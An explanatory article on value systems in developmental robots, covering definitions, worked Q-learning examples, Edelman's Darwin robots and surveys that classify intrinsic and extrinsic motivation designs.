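# Value systems in developmental robots: how artificial agents acquire and represent values

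## What is a value system in a robot?

A value system is the part of a learning robot that signals which events matter to the robot, and so directs what it attends to, learns and does. The term is used mostly in developmental robotics, a field that formed around 2000 and combines robotics with developmental psychology and neuroscience. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) describe two kinds of work in the field. Some researchers build theories of infant development into robots to test the theories, and others borrow from infant development hoping to build better robots. Both groups want a machine that keeps learning for a long time without an engineer's supervision, so they have to explain why the machine would do anything at all.

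For most robots, an engineer decides in advance what the robot should do. An engineer tells a welding arm where to weld. Even a robot that learns usually learns one task, which an engineer chose, using a score that the engineer wrote. *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2001), the short *Science* article that became the field's founding statement, describes three earlier approaches to building intelligent machines. Engineers had programmed machines directly for a task, "spoon-fed" human-edited data to a task-specific learning program, or let robots evolve over generations by survival of the fittest. *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Michigan State University's project page for Weng's robots, objects to task-by-task programming on practical grounds, because vision, speech, language and motivation have turned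 out to be too "muddy" for anyone to program well by hand.

A developmental roboticist writes a program that specifies no task, and the robot learns from experience once it is switched on. Its tasks come later, from people and places the programmer has never seen.

A robot's value system determines which events count as better than others, which the robot needs to know to improve with experience. For example, a small wheeled robot might be in an office corridor with a camera, a battery and a charging dock somewhere around the corner, but no assigned task. At each moment it can drive on, turn left, turn right or stay put, and nothing in the camera image marks the dock as more important than the carpet. If it picks actions at random, it will wander until the battery dies, and if it runs on fixed reflexes, it will behave the same way next month as today. Without a task to rank events, its value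 system has to favour things that are useful across tasks nobody has thought of yet, such as a charged battery, an undamaged bumper or a corner of the building the robot can't yet predict. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, include this requirement in their design principles for robots as the "value principle", which they describe as being about why an agent does anything in the first place.

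### Drives, goals and two kinds of motivation

The corridor robot's designer might add a signal, called a drive, that grows as the battery charge falls below a preferred level. The idea comes from an older psychological theory that a departure from some optimal bodily condition pushes an animal to restore it.

A drive for energy is an extrinsic motivation, meaning a motivation to obtain something outside learning itself. Other examples are drives for safety or for completing a task. Intrinsic motivation comes from the agent's own learning or abilities. A robot that heads for the unfamiliar end of the corridor because it predicts badly there is intrinsically motivated, and so is one that repeats a difficult turn because it is getting better at it. The word "intrinsic" can mislead because it describes what the signal measures, not who put the signal there. A programmer writes the code that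 measures unfamiliarity as well as the code that reads the battery.

A goal is an outcome that the agent tries to bring about, such as touching the dock. The value, in this case energy, makes that outcome worth pursuing. One value can give rise to many goals, since the robot could also get energy by finding a second dock or parking next to a person who will plug it in. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, separates values from goal pursuit in the robot's architecture. The value system picks out important stimuli and triggers the formation of goals, and a separate behavioural system then pursues those goals by reflex, learning, planning or some other process.

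### Innate and acquired value

Huang and Weng (2002), in *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, call the value system that a robot has at "birth" its innate value system, and say that the programmer designs it. It has a spatial part and a temporal part. The spatial part assigns value according to which sensor a signal comes from, so a signal from a pain sensor is negative and a sweet taste is positive. The temporal part changes these values as a signal persists, much as a newborn feels a long-lasting pain less sharply than its onset. A human teacher can also press the robot's "good" and "bad" buttons, whose values of +1 and −1 are built in rather than learned.

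Other preferences, called acquired values, form through experience. If a green lamp always glows above the dock, the robot may come to value the lamp although no one programmed it to. Lungarella and colleagues take the distinction between innate and acquired value from *Value-dependent selection in the brain* (Friston, Tononi and colleagues, 1994), a simulation study in which "innate value" refers to the brain's built-in response to cues that have been important in evolution. Natural selection supplied those responses in animals, while a robot gets them from a designer or sometimes from simulated evolution.

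### How a reward turns into a preference

The step from innate to acquired value sounds mysterious until one sees the arithmetic. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from reward, a number that it receives after each action and tries to accumulate. Rewards on their own are shortsighted. Turning the corner towards the dock earns nothing, and only touching the dock does. So the agent also learns a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a state or an action. Huang and Weng use a common method called Q-learning, which keeps one such estimate, the Q-value, for every action in every situation, and revises it after each step:

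new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best next estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount γ gives less weight to rewards further in the future. The "best next estimate" is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the agent's new situation.

Take the learning rate of 0.8 and the discount of 0.9 that Huang and Weng chose for their simulations, and put the corridor robot right in front of its dock. It has never driven forward from here, so its old estimate for doing so is 0. It drives forward, touches the dock and receives a reward of 1. Now it is sitting on the dock, where the best available action (staying there) already has an estimate of 0.5. The new estimate for driving forward is

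0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.8 × (1 + 0.45) = 1.16

The result is higher than the reward of 1 because it includes some of what the robot can expect afterwards. If the same thing happens again, the estimate rises to about 1.39, and with more repetition it settles at 1.45.

One step earlier, at the corner, the robot turns towards the dock and receives a reward of 0. The turn brings it to a place where the best action has an estimate of 1.16, so the estimate for turning becomes 0.8 × (0 + 0.9 × 1.16), or about 0.84. Turning has never produced a reward itself, but it now has a positive estimate because it leads to an action that does. This is about the simplest case of acquired value, and the same calculation run over many steps can give value to actions taken long before the robot reaches the dock.

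The robot uses these estimates to choose its actions. Always taking the action with the highest estimate is risky early on, when most of the estimates are poor, so Huang and Weng make the choice partly random. Under their method, Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power Q/τ, where Q is the action's estimate and τ is a "temperature". Suppose the robot has three actions with estimates of 1.16, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 10, where their simulation starts, it picks the first action about 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks that action about 84% of the time.

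Huang and Weng also rely on Q-learning to cope with human teachers, who reward late and sometimes press the wrong button. It handles late rewards well, as the corner example shows, but it handles mistakes less well, at least with a learning rate this high. If the docking estimate has settled at 1.45 and somebody presses "bad" by accident, so that the robot receives −1 instead of 1, the estimate drops to −0.15 in a single step. With a learning rate of 0.1 it would drop only to 1.25, but the robot would also take longer to learn everything else.

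Q-learning works out the consequences of rewards, but the rewards have to come from outside the algorithm. If every reward and every initial estimate is 0, every update returns 0. In an ordinary application, an engineer chooses the rewards to suit a task, whereas in a developmental robot the value system generates them. Merrick's architecture is a particularly pure example. A model of motivation produces the reward used in the Q-learning update, and the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, with no random exploration, so any exploring it does has to come from the motivation model.

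### Three definitions compared

Researchers roughly agree on the purpose of a value system, but agree less on its definition. Merrick defines it as "a subsystem that mediates the saliency of environmental stimuli" for an agent, where saliency is how strongly something stands out as calling for a response. For Huang and Weng, a value system signals salient sensory inputs, modulates the mapping from inputs to actions, and evaluates candidate actions. Krichmar and Röhrbein's (2013) editorial on robots with brain-inspired controllers, *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, describes a value system as "a basic assumption of what is good and bad" for the agent.

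These definitions give different results for a robot that swings its camera towards any loud noise and does nothing else. On Merrick's wording it has a value system, though a minimal one, because something in it makes loud noises stand out. On Huang and Weng's wording it does not, because nothing in it compares one action with another. It also seems to fail Krichmar and Röhrbein's test, because a loud noise is neither good nor bad for this robot. Salience does not indicate whether something is good or bad. A fire and a free charging dock are both highly salient, but a robot should respond to them differently.

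Part of the disagreement is that the definitions describe different things. Merrick's and Huang and Weng's describe machinery, while Krichmar and Röhrbein's describes the assumptions built into it. The definitions differ much less in working robots. Merrick feeds the motivation signal into reinforcement learning as reward, so her robots do rank actions, and Krichmar and Röhrbein begin their account with systems that signal the salience of cues to an animal's nervous system. Huang and Weng's definition is probably the most useful for someone building a robot, because it lists what the component has to do. Krichmar and Röhrbein's is useful for making clear that some assumptions are unavoidable.

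Krichmar and Röhrbein add that value need not be based on reward, since curiosity, harm, novelty and uncertainty can all provide a value signal. The apparent conflict with the previous section is mostly a difference in usage. By "reward" they mean something like food or praise, while in reinforcement learning a reward is any number that the agent accumulates, including a measure of novelty.

A robot's value system weights signals, and none of these definitions concerns values in the moral sense, such as honesty, loyalty and fairness, which a person can state, argue for and feel ashamed of betraying. "Value" also has a purely numerical sense, as in "value function", which Friston uses in *The free-energy principle* when he glosses value as expected reward or expected utility. In this sense, a robot may attach a high value to pushing a cup off a table because it predicts a lot of reward for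 doing so, without believing that the cup ought to be on the floor. Huang and Weng mention that a wide range of social factors shapes an adult human's value system, but say that their own work covers only some basic low-level mechanisms.

### Where the term came from

The term "value system" comes from neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, first formulated in 1978. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) bases the theory on two facts that are hard to reconcile with the view of the brain as a computer. Brains differ in their wiring far more than any engineer would tolerate in a machine, and the world is not already divided into objects and events for a newborn animal. He proposes that the brain works by selection. Development produces many varied neuronal groups, or clusters of strongly interconnected neurons, and experience then strengthens the connections of the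 groups whose activity leads to adaptive behaviour.

Selection needs a criterion, and value provides it. One of Edelman's examples is "seeing is better than not seeing". In a simulated nervous system, this becomes a rule that strengthens whichever connections were active just before the centre of the retina received strong stimulation. The rule contains no instructions for moving an eye, but in Darwin III, one of a series of automata that Edelman's group built, an eye under this kind of rule came to follow moving objects. When the researchers removed the value networks, the behaviour no longer converged, which is fairly direct evidence that it depended on the value signal. However, Darwin III is a simulation, and Edelman concedes that his group's choices of networks and stimuli could have unintentionally biased the outcome.

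Robotics took up the idea through two main lines of work. One was Weng's programme of autonomous mental development at Michigan State University, whose robot SAIL used Huang and Weng's value system. *Developmental Robots*, a paper from the same group, describes people "raising" a robot through "robot sitting" and "robot schools" instead of programming it. The other included Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier's book *Understanding Intelligence*, which argued that an autonomous agent must have "a means of 'judging' what is good for it and what is not". Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard later credited Edelman with the term and distinguished explicit from implicit value. An explicit value system produces an internal signal after an action, and that signal modulates learning. Value is implicit when an outside observer can see that a built-in feature, such as a learning rule that picks up correlations,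 benefits the agent, although nothing inside the agent signals "good" or "bad".

In *Value Signals and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo question whether judging should be the job of a separate module. They point out that the researchers who favoured this design had mostly rejected old-fashioned artificial intelligence for its rigid, disembodied rules, yet their module applies fixed criteria to fixed sensory states and doesn't itself learn. It depends on its dedicated input and output channels staying intact, and it can handle only situations that its designer foresaw. Rohde and Di Paolo quote the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska, who had asked whether a value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine".

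Pfeifer and Scheier described part of the difficulty as a trade-off. A very specific value system leaves a robot little flexibility, while a very general one hardly constrains what it does. The value "touch the dock" will get the corridor robot charged but teach it nothing else, whereas "seek out whatever is unfamiliar" may take it anywhere, including to a staircase where it could fall. In 2005 Pfeifer and colleagues called value systems central to the design of agents and wrote that no generally accepted solution seemed to exist. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, still hold that a robot in a changing environment must weigh risk, reward and uncertainty by "some notion of value", which leaves open what that notion should be.

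## How have value-system designs been classified?

Researchers have never settled on one definition of a value system, but they have still had to classify the systems they built. The main attempt is Kathryn Merrick's survey *Value Systems for Developmental Cognitive Robotics*, published in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2017. (Merrick also publishes as Kathryn Kasmarik, according to her UNSW profile, *Professor Kathryn Kasmarik*.) Yang's 2023 survey, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, draws heavily on Merrick's, and Yang has since added work published up to 2025. Yang uses utility theory, which represents an agent's preferences as numbers, and so describes a value system mostly as a way of assigning utilities.

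### A network of weighted connections

Merrick described a value system as a network, and Yang adopts this description. Input nodes respond to stimuli, such as a green lamp or a low battery, and output nodes trigger behaviour. Each connection has a weight, and the total strength of the path from an input to an output indicates how likely the robot is to respond to that stimulus with that behaviour.

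Suppose the corridor robot has an input node for the green lamp, an internal node for "dock nearby" and an output node for driving forward. The connection from the lamp to "dock nearby" has a weight of 0.8, and the one from "dock nearby" to driving forward has a weight of 0.5. Yang doesn't specify how weights along a path combine, but if they multiply, the path has a strength of 0.4. After the robot has found the dock under the lamp a few more times, the first weight might rise to 1, raising the path's strength to 0.5. In this picture, innate value is the set of weights the robot starts with, and acquired value is the changes experience makes to them.

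The nodes can be neurons, clusters of similar observations, or decision points in a tree, and the whole network can be a plain table. In the Q-learning robot from the previous section, for example, being in front of the dock is an input node, driving forward is an output node, and the connection between them has a weight of 1.16.

Citing Merrick again, Yang describes two common rules for updating such numbers. One is Q-learning, and the other gives a value to the situation as a whole instead of to each action in it:

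new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next situation − old value)

The two rules use nearly the same arithmetic but give the robot different information. A robot with Q-values can compare "turn left" with "drive on" directly, but a robot that has only the values of the corner (0.84) and the carpet (0.1) must also predict which action leads to the corner. The simple network of stimuli and responses doesn't provide a way to do this, so Merrick describes a second version of the network, in which paths run from a stimulus through a response to the stimulus that the robot expects next.

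Describing value systems as networks helps in comparing designs that otherwise look very different, but the description excludes very little. A thermostat fits it, with an input node for "too cold" strongly connected to an output node for "heater on". Almost any controller that links sensors to actions through adjustable numbers would fit too. The description therefore shows where a robot stores its values, but a further criterion is needed to explain what makes them values.

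### Three families of design

Yang sorts existing systems into neuroanatomical systems, artificial neural network systems and motivational systems.

Neuroanatomical systems copy the structure and physiology of real brains. Their builders often want to test a theory of the brain, and the robot gives the theory a body and an environment. According to Yang, the most common building block is the leaky integrator, a model neuron whose activity builds up with input and drains away without it:

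dx/dt = −Lx + I

Here x is the neuron's activity, I is its input and L is the rate of leakage. With a steady input of 1 and a leak of 0.5 per second, the activity settles at 2, where the leak cancels the input. When the input stops, the activity halves about every 1.4 seconds. Researchers also use these units to model novelty. A unit stays active for a while after a stimulus, so its activity is a simple record of how recently the robot met that stimulus.

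Artificial neural network systems are more abstract. They use adjustable connections but aren't designed to match particular brain regions. Yang's examples include a controller that maximises predictive information (how much a robot's past sensor readings reveal about its future ones) and the Lego robot on which Merrick compared several motivations in 2010.

Motivational systems treat the robot as an agent that acts to satisfy its innate values, typically by reinforcement learning. Yang places Huang and Weng's SAIL in this category, along with robots that seek learning progress and robots that look for food and water.

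These families overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "Neuroanatomical" and "artificial neural network" describe how a system computes value, while "motivational" mostly describes what the system is for, so a single robot can easily belong to two families. Merrick's Lego robot has a neural network, a model of motivation and Q-learning, and Yang discusses it under both neural networks and motivational systems. A model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, appears under neuroanatomy although its inputs include fear and hunger, which are motivations. Yang also notes, citing Merrick's survey, that designers increasingly blur the distinction between the two neural families.

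The families are still useful because they correspond roughly to research communities, which helps a reader guess whether a paper will judge the robot by comparing it with a brain or by its behaviour. They are much less useful to an engineer who wants to know what a robot will do.

### Four properties a value system should have

Yang also lists four properties that an artificial value system should have: prediction, task-independence, self-regulation and development, and value-based learning. Yang credits the list to Edelman's 1978 essay on neuronal group selection and to the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's 2000 review of reward signals in the brain.

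That credit is probably a mistake. Begum and Karray list the same four properties in very similar words in their 2009 book chapter, *Computational Intelligence Techniques in Bio-inspired Robotics*. They cite Schultz and Edelman only for the value systems of primates, their benchmark, and then state for themselves what a robot's version should do. Unless an earlier source turns up, the list is theirs, and it describes what two roboticists wanted from a value system rather than a finding of neuroscience.

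Begum and Karray define prediction as the robot's ability to infer the consequences of an action before carrying it out. A robot that has only Q-values arguably lacks this ability, because a Q-value predicts only how much reward will follow. The Q-value of 1.16, for example, does not indicate whether the robot will end up on a dock or next to a person holding a charger.

Task-independence means the value system helps the robot learn in general, without an instructor. Begum and Karray allow some help early on, as parents give children, as long as it fades. By this standard, the "good" and "bad" buttons on SAIL are acceptable for a young robot, but a robot that still needs them after years of operation has not developed a value system of its own.

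Begum and Karray call the next property "developmental". A system may start with innate values, which they describe as importance assigned to actions in advance, but it must be plastic enough to acquire others by interacting with its surroundings. Yang adds self-regulation to this property, borrowing a psychological account of how people consciously manage their thoughts, emotions and behaviour. This addition is hard to apply to robots, because although one can check whether a robot's preferences changed with experience, it is much less clear what would count as a robot consciously managing its emotions.

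In value-based learning, the value signal adjusts learning itself, for instance by changing the learning rate. A robot with a fixed rate can be quick to learn or hard to mislead, but not both, as the accidental press of the "bad" button showed. A system with value-based learning could use a high rate for important events and a low one otherwise, though it would have to judge correctly which events are important.

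### Three robots compared

The most concrete part of Yang's scheme is a table of 21 entries, each describing a robot or simulation by the type of value it uses, the data structure that stores the value, how the values start and how they change. Four entries describe Yang's own systems. The other 17 all cite papers from 2000 to 2016 and may have come from Merrick's survey, although Yang doesn't give a source for the list.

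Three of the older entries show how the columns work:

| Robot | What it values | Data structure | Starting values | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | Taste (extrinsic) | Neural network | From experience | Synaptic rules |
| SAIL | Novelty (intrinsic) | Regression tree | Random | Q-learning |
| AIBO dog | Competence progress (intrinsic) | Stored examples | Random | Nearest neighbour |

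NOMAD is a mobile robot from Edelman's group. When it "tastes" an object, the taste signal changes the connections between its visual and motor neurons, so that seeing similar objects later triggers a suitable movement. The robot SAIL seeks unfamiliar views. Its regression tree groups similar inputs through branching tests, and Q-learning attaches values to actions. In an experiment by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, Sony's robot dog AIBO stored past experiences and based its predictions on the one most like its current situation.

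Of the five columns, "what it values" is by far the most informative about behaviour. SAIL would presumably still look for unfamiliar views if an engineer replaced its regression tree with a neural network, though it might learn faster or slower. Replacing novelty with taste would change its behaviour altogether. Computing technique is a poor basis for classifying a system when the technique is interchangeable. Begum and Karray sort five value systems by technique, yet their table records that the AIBO design works with a neural network or "any standard learning algorithm".

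The column for starting values is the most misleading. Yang explains that it covers the initial values that affect early behaviour and innate value, and enters "random" for SAIL. But Huang and Weng chose SAIL's responses to pain, sweetness and the teaching buttons in advance. The entry makes sense only if it refers to the part of SAIL that learns, which starts without useful estimates. Something similar must be true of NOMAD, which can learn from experience which objects taste good only if it already responds to taste. So the column mostly records how learning begins and omits the preferences that the designer supplied.

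### Which values count as intrinsic?

Yang labels nine of the entries intrinsic, eight extrinsic and four combined. Several of these labels don't fit the definition Yang adopts elsewhere in the survey, in which extrinsic motivation drives an agent to acquire material resources such as food and water, and intrinsic motivation drives it to acquire knowledge and skills.

The clearest case is a system by Georg Martius, Ralf Der and Nihat Ay. In the table, Yang calls its value "empowerment" and labels it extrinsic, but in the text, Yang describes work by the same group as an intrinsic motivation system that maximises predictive information. Predictive information depends on what a robot's sensors actually register over time, whereas empowerment is the amount of influence, in bits, that its actions could have on what it later senses. The corridor robot has 2 bits of empowerment at a junction from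 which it can reliably reach four distinguishable places in a given stretch of time, and 1 bit in a dead end where it can only stay put or back out.

Most researchers class empowerment as intrinsic because it measures what the agent is able to do and is not a material resource like a charged battery. One can argue that it is extrinsic, since a robot that drives to the junction to keep its options open isn't necessarily learning anything there, and its influence depends on the building's layout as much as on its skills. But Yang's own definition gives little support for that label.

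Three more extrinsic entries look doubtful:

- "Behaviour cycles", the value in another Lego robot of Merrick's, are patterns in the robot's own activity, and a robot doesn't consume them or bring them home.
- "Predicting error" is the label for a paper called *A Curious Emergence of Reaching*, and poor prediction is a standard measure of novelty.
- "Changing environment" is the label for GRAIL, a robot architecture whose creators describe it in their title as being for "intrinsically-motivated learning".

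Reclassifying these three entries and the "empowerment" entry as intrinsic would leave 13 intrinsic entries and four extrinsic ones. With the corrected labels, the older entries show that the field worked mostly on curiosity and related motivations, while only a handful of projects addressed bodily needs. The original count suggests an almost even split.

The combined entries have the opposite problem, because their values are hard to call intrinsic at all on Yang's definition. Yang describes these values as energy, safety and tasks; energy and a victim to be rescued; survival and pursuit; and survival and tasks. The best defence of the label is that these systems come from a hierarchy of needs with learning at the top, and learning for its own sake would be intrinsic. But pursuing an evader and rescuing a victim are specific tasks, so these entries also fit poorly with the requirement that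 a value system be task-independent.

Part of the confusion may come from Yang, who defines innate value, need, motivation and drive together as the plasticity to encode feedback from the environment. But plasticity produces acquired values, whereas innate values exist before any feedback.

### Other ways of sorting

In a 2010 paper, Merrick grouped theories of motivation by the science they come from. Biological theories include drives, arousal and neuromodulation, in which brain chemicals change activity and learning across wide areas of the nervous system. Cognitive theories describe the mind without reference to the body, and include curiosity, achievement motivation and intrinsic motivation. Social theories concern how people interact, such as by conforming. Combined theories, such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, draw on several of these.

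This grouping also mixes what an agent values with how it computes value, since a drive for energy specifies something to want and neuromodulation is a way of broadcasting a signal. But it includes a social category, which Yang's table lacks, and this makes a gap in the research easier to see. Merrick found that designers of artificial systems had worked mainly on the biological and cognitive theories. Her main example of a social value system was a software model of creativity by Rob Saunders and John Gero. She also called combined artificial systems an open challenge, but she meant systems that combine biological, cognitive and social motives. Yang uses the term for systems that combine intrinsic and extrinsic motives, so the four combined entries in Yang's table don't necessarily meet Merrick's challenge.

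Merrick also reports a finer division of cognitive value systems, taken from Oudeyer and colleagues. Error maximisation sends a robot towards whatever it currently predicts badly. Progress maximisation is meant to keep the robot from being drawn indefinitely to random events, which stay unpredictable however long it watches them. Similarity-based progress maximisation also considers which situations resemble each other. The scheme is narrow, but it classifies systems by the quantity they try to increase, which directly affects behaviour. Yang labels both SAIL and the AIBO dog "intrinsic". Under the scheme from Oudeyer and colleagues, SAIL's search for novelty counts as error maximisation and the dog's value system as similarity-based progress maximisation, so one would expect the two robots to behave differently in front of a flickering screen.

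Other surveys classify whole cognitive systems. Vernon, Metta and Sandini (2007) divide them into cognitivist systems, which manipulate symbols; emergent systems, which include neural networks and dynamical systems; and hybrids of the two. Yang uses nearly the same division, based on earlier reviews, the latest from 2025. Value is only a small part of such schemes. Yang checks whether 18 architectures cover perception, attention, motivation and five other abilities, and credits only eight with motivation. The other ten include SASE, which comes from the same group as SAIL.

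Yang's survey seems to be the most recent attempt to classify robots' value systems, and its column for what a robot values is more useful to a builder than its three families. A better scheme would record separately what raises the value signal, what machinery computes it, and which preferences the designer put in. Even that would assume that one can find the value system inside the robot. Rohde and Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce agents that generate a signal matching their own performance. Such a signal looks like a value signal from the outside, but an agent could produce it without using it to guide anything, and none of these classifications covers that case.

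## What happens when a robot's values imitate the brain's chemical signals?

The builder of a neuromodulatory value system wires the value signal into the rule that changes the robot's connections. This ensures that the robot uses the signal, whereas Rohde and Di Paolo's agents might never use theirs. The design copies neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin. Friston and colleagues considered neuromodulatory systems well suited to carrying value because they respond to innately important cues and send their response to many parts of the brain at once.

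Roboticists imitate the brain's chemical signals with a small group of simulated neurons, sometimes only one. Particular sensors activate the group, which sends the same number to a large part of the network.

### From an event to a changed connection

Suppose the corridor robot has one unit that responds to the green lamp and another that drives the wheels forward, with a weak connection of 0.2 between them. When the robot touches its dock, the contact activates a value unit, which broadcasts its activity to every connection that can learn. Each connection then changes by

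change = learning rate × input activity × output activity × value signal

Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule because it multiplies three signals. The value signal restricts learning to around the time that something important happens. Without it, the rule would strengthen every connection whose two ends were active together, and the robot would learn any coincidence it encountered in the corridor.

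The lamp has probably left the camera image by the time the robot reaches the dock, so the lamp unit has to stay active for a while. The leaky integrator from the previous section keeps it active. With the same input and leak as before, the unit's activity is 2 when the lamp disappears and then halves every 1.4 seconds.

If the robot docks 1.4 seconds after losing sight of the lamp, the lamp unit is still at 1. With the forward unit and the value unit also at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the connection grows by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3. If the robot docks seven seconds after, the lamp unit has dropped to about 0.06 and the connection grows by only 0.006. The leak therefore determines how long the robot can take to dock and still strengthen the connection substantially.

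The broadcast is indiscriminate. A unit that responds to the hum of the ventilation is also active at the dock, so its connection to the wheels grows too. In *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices*, Edelman (2007) gives a rule for his group's robots that limits this unwanted growth in two ways. It weakens connections between units whose firing is poorly correlated, and it lets connections drift back towards their original strength when nothing renews them.

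### Striped blocks and blobs

In *Synthetic neural modeling applied to a real-world artifact*, Edelman, Reeke and colleagues (1992) described a real robot driven by a simulated nervous system. They called the robot NOMAD, for "neurally organized, multiply adaptive device", and the complete system Darwin IV. After training, the robot could follow a moving light and gather coloured blocks at a home position. It also learned to sort the blocks by colour, using value signals from a "snout" that sensed how well each block conducted electricity.

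Darwin VII, a later system in the series, has a wheeled base 16 inches across, a camera, microphones and a gripper. Its simulated nervous system has about 20,000 units, each representing roughly 100 real neurons, and about 450,000 connections. A cluster of computers ran the simulation and exchanged signals with the robot by radio. Each cycle took about 200 milliseconds.

The robot operated in an enclosure with black walls and a black floor, where the researchers scattered metal cubes 6 cm wide. Cubes with stripes on top conducted well and emitted a 3.9 kHz tone, while cubes with blobs conducted poorly and emitted a 3.3 kHz tone. High conductivity counted as a good taste, though Edelman said in an interview with Web of Stories that it could as well have been the reverse.

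At first only taste could make Darwin VII respond to a block as good or bad. It drove forward by default, steered towards anything that stood out against the floor, and closed its gripper on whatever entered it. A good taste activated one group of motor neurons for approaching, and a bad taste activated another for backing away, both through fixed connections. Either taste also activated the value system, which amplified learning in the visual, auditory and motor pathways. The amplification peaked about a second after the value system first responded and ended within two. During that time, the connections from the current visual pattern to the active motor group could strengthen.

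At first, Darwin VII picked up both kinds of block equally often. After 10 encounters with each kind, it responded correctly to more than 90% of the blocks before tasting them. Edelman's group repeated the training with seven "subjects", which shared one body but had different random starting connections and separate histories.

The value system in this design responds to good and bad tastes alike. Its signal marks a moment as worth learning from, while fixed wiring from taste to approach or retreat determines what counts as good or bad. Krichmar and Röhrbein's "basic assumption of what is good and bad" is therefore mostly outside the component called the "value system". An engineer who wanted Darwin VII to approach blobs would have to rewire its taste reflexes but would not need to change the value system.

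Edelman writes that such devices, unlike programmed robots, must learn to categorise signals "without a priori instruction". Nobody labelled the blocks for Darwin VII, but it had more help than this phrase suggests. Its designers gave it early visual units that respond to blobs and to short horizontal and vertical lines, the patterns on the blocks. They also gave it the ability to steer towards objects, which they took from an earlier study. The robot still had to form its own response to each pattern in a higher visual area and learn which pattern went with which taste.

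### What a robot loses without acquired value

Darwin VII's value system can also come to respond to sights and sounds, because its inputs from the visual and auditory areas can change through learning. In *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, Sporns et al. (2001) tested what this learning adds, using an earlier robot, Darwin V. Like Darwin VII, it explored an area with striped objects that tasted good and blob-covered objects that tasted bad.

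At the start, only taste triggered Darwin V's value system, so its value was entirely innate. Each taste then changed two sets of connections. One set ran from visual to motor neurons and let the robot learn to approach stripes and reject blobs on sight. The other ran from the visual areas to the value system. As these connections grew, the sight of an object began to trigger a value signal before the robot tasted it, which is a direct example of acquired value.

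When Sporns et al. then disabled acquired value, the value signal no longer transferred to stimuli that came before a taste. The robot could still learn to avoid blobs, but it rapidly lost the habit, a process psychologists call extinction.

The extinction probably happens because a robot that backs away from blobs never tastes them, so nothing renews the connection and it drifts back. Suppose training raises a connection from 0.1 to 0.5, the robot needs at least 0.3 to react, and a tenth of the remaining gain disappears with every block it avoids. The connection falls below 0.3 after seven blocks, and the robot starts picking up bad-tasting blocks again. The habit of approaching stripes doesn't fade this way because the robot tastes every striped block it grips. With acquired value intact, the sight of blobs triggers a value signal while the robot is backing away, and the signal strengthens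 the connection again.

Acquired value also let the robot build one learned association on another. When a sound reliably came before a bad-tasting object appeared, Darwin V first learned to reject the object on sight, and then on hearing the sound alone. Q-learning similarly passes value back from the dock to the corner before it. Sporns et al. also compare their model with reinforcement learning.

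Because avoidance renews itself, a robot that avoided every blob would never detect that the tastes had been swapped. Edelman reports that his group did swap them and that its devices relearned, so the avoidance can be overcome. The robot still made mistakes in up to a tenth of its encounters, and an occasional mistaken grip might be enough to start the relearning.

Friston and colleagues had cut a similar connection in their 1994 simulation, between a visual area and a model of part of the amygdala. According to Wu, in *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, the simulated animal could still form conditioned reflexes without it, but less efficiently. Wu argues that the intact connection also gives the system a feeling of threat and then of relief, but nothing in the simulation measures feeling. Wu's narrower claim is that once anticipation feeds back into the value system, an agent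 can keep avoiding a danger after contact with it ends. This fits what happened in Darwin V.

### Learning from better and worse than expected

Darwin X, a larger system with about 90,000 units, has a value signal that can be negative. Edelman's group gave it a dry version of a standard test for rats, in which the animal swims around a tank to find a platform hidden under the surface. Darwin X searched a 16-by-14-foot enclosure for a disc of black paper on the black floor. Its camera couldn't detect the disc, but an infrared sensor could at close range. Coloured strips on the walls served as landmarks.

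When the robot reaches the disc, the learning signal is the reward minus what the value system had predicted 13 simulation cycles, or about 2.6 seconds, earlier. On the first visit the prediction is near 0 and the reward is 1, so the signal is close to 1 and the robot learns a lot. Suppose that after several visits the nearby landmarks raise the value system's activity to 0.8. The disc then produces a signal of only 0.2, because most of the reward was expected. Between rewards, the signal is the change in the prediction. If the robot turns towards the disc and its prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the connections behind that choice grow stronger. They weaken if the prediction falls or the robot hits a wall.

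Nine subjects had 16 trials each. The median search time fell from 532.1 seconds in the first four trials to 223.5 seconds in the last four. That is still long for a room of that size, given that the trained robot took a fairly direct route, but the robot spent much of the time looking around. It stopped after about every eight seconds of driving and spent at least nine seconds comparing three directions. When the researchers removed the disc, a trained Darwin X searched mainly where the disc had been, as a trained rat does.

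### A robot that turns anxious or curious

In the Darwin robots the value signal mainly controls learning, but neuromodulators in animals also shift behaviour directly. Dopamine affects how much an animal seeks reward and novelty, and serotonin affects how anxious it is and how strongly it avoids harm. In *A neurorobotic platform to test the influence of neuromodulatory signaling*, Krichmar (2013) built a robot called CarlRoomba to study the balance between these two influences. His model had only 12 neurons and was less biologically detailed than an earlier one he had made with Cox.

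CarlRoomba ran on an iRobot Create, a relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and chose among four ready-made behaviours. Krichmar classed wall-following and searching for the docking station as anxious, and driving into open space and approaching an object as curious. The robot's dopamine neuron favoured the curious behaviours, while its serotonin neuron favoured the anxious ones and inhibited the dopamine neuron. A narrow object within a metre excited the dopamine neuron, a bright light excited the serotonin neuron, and a bump excited both.

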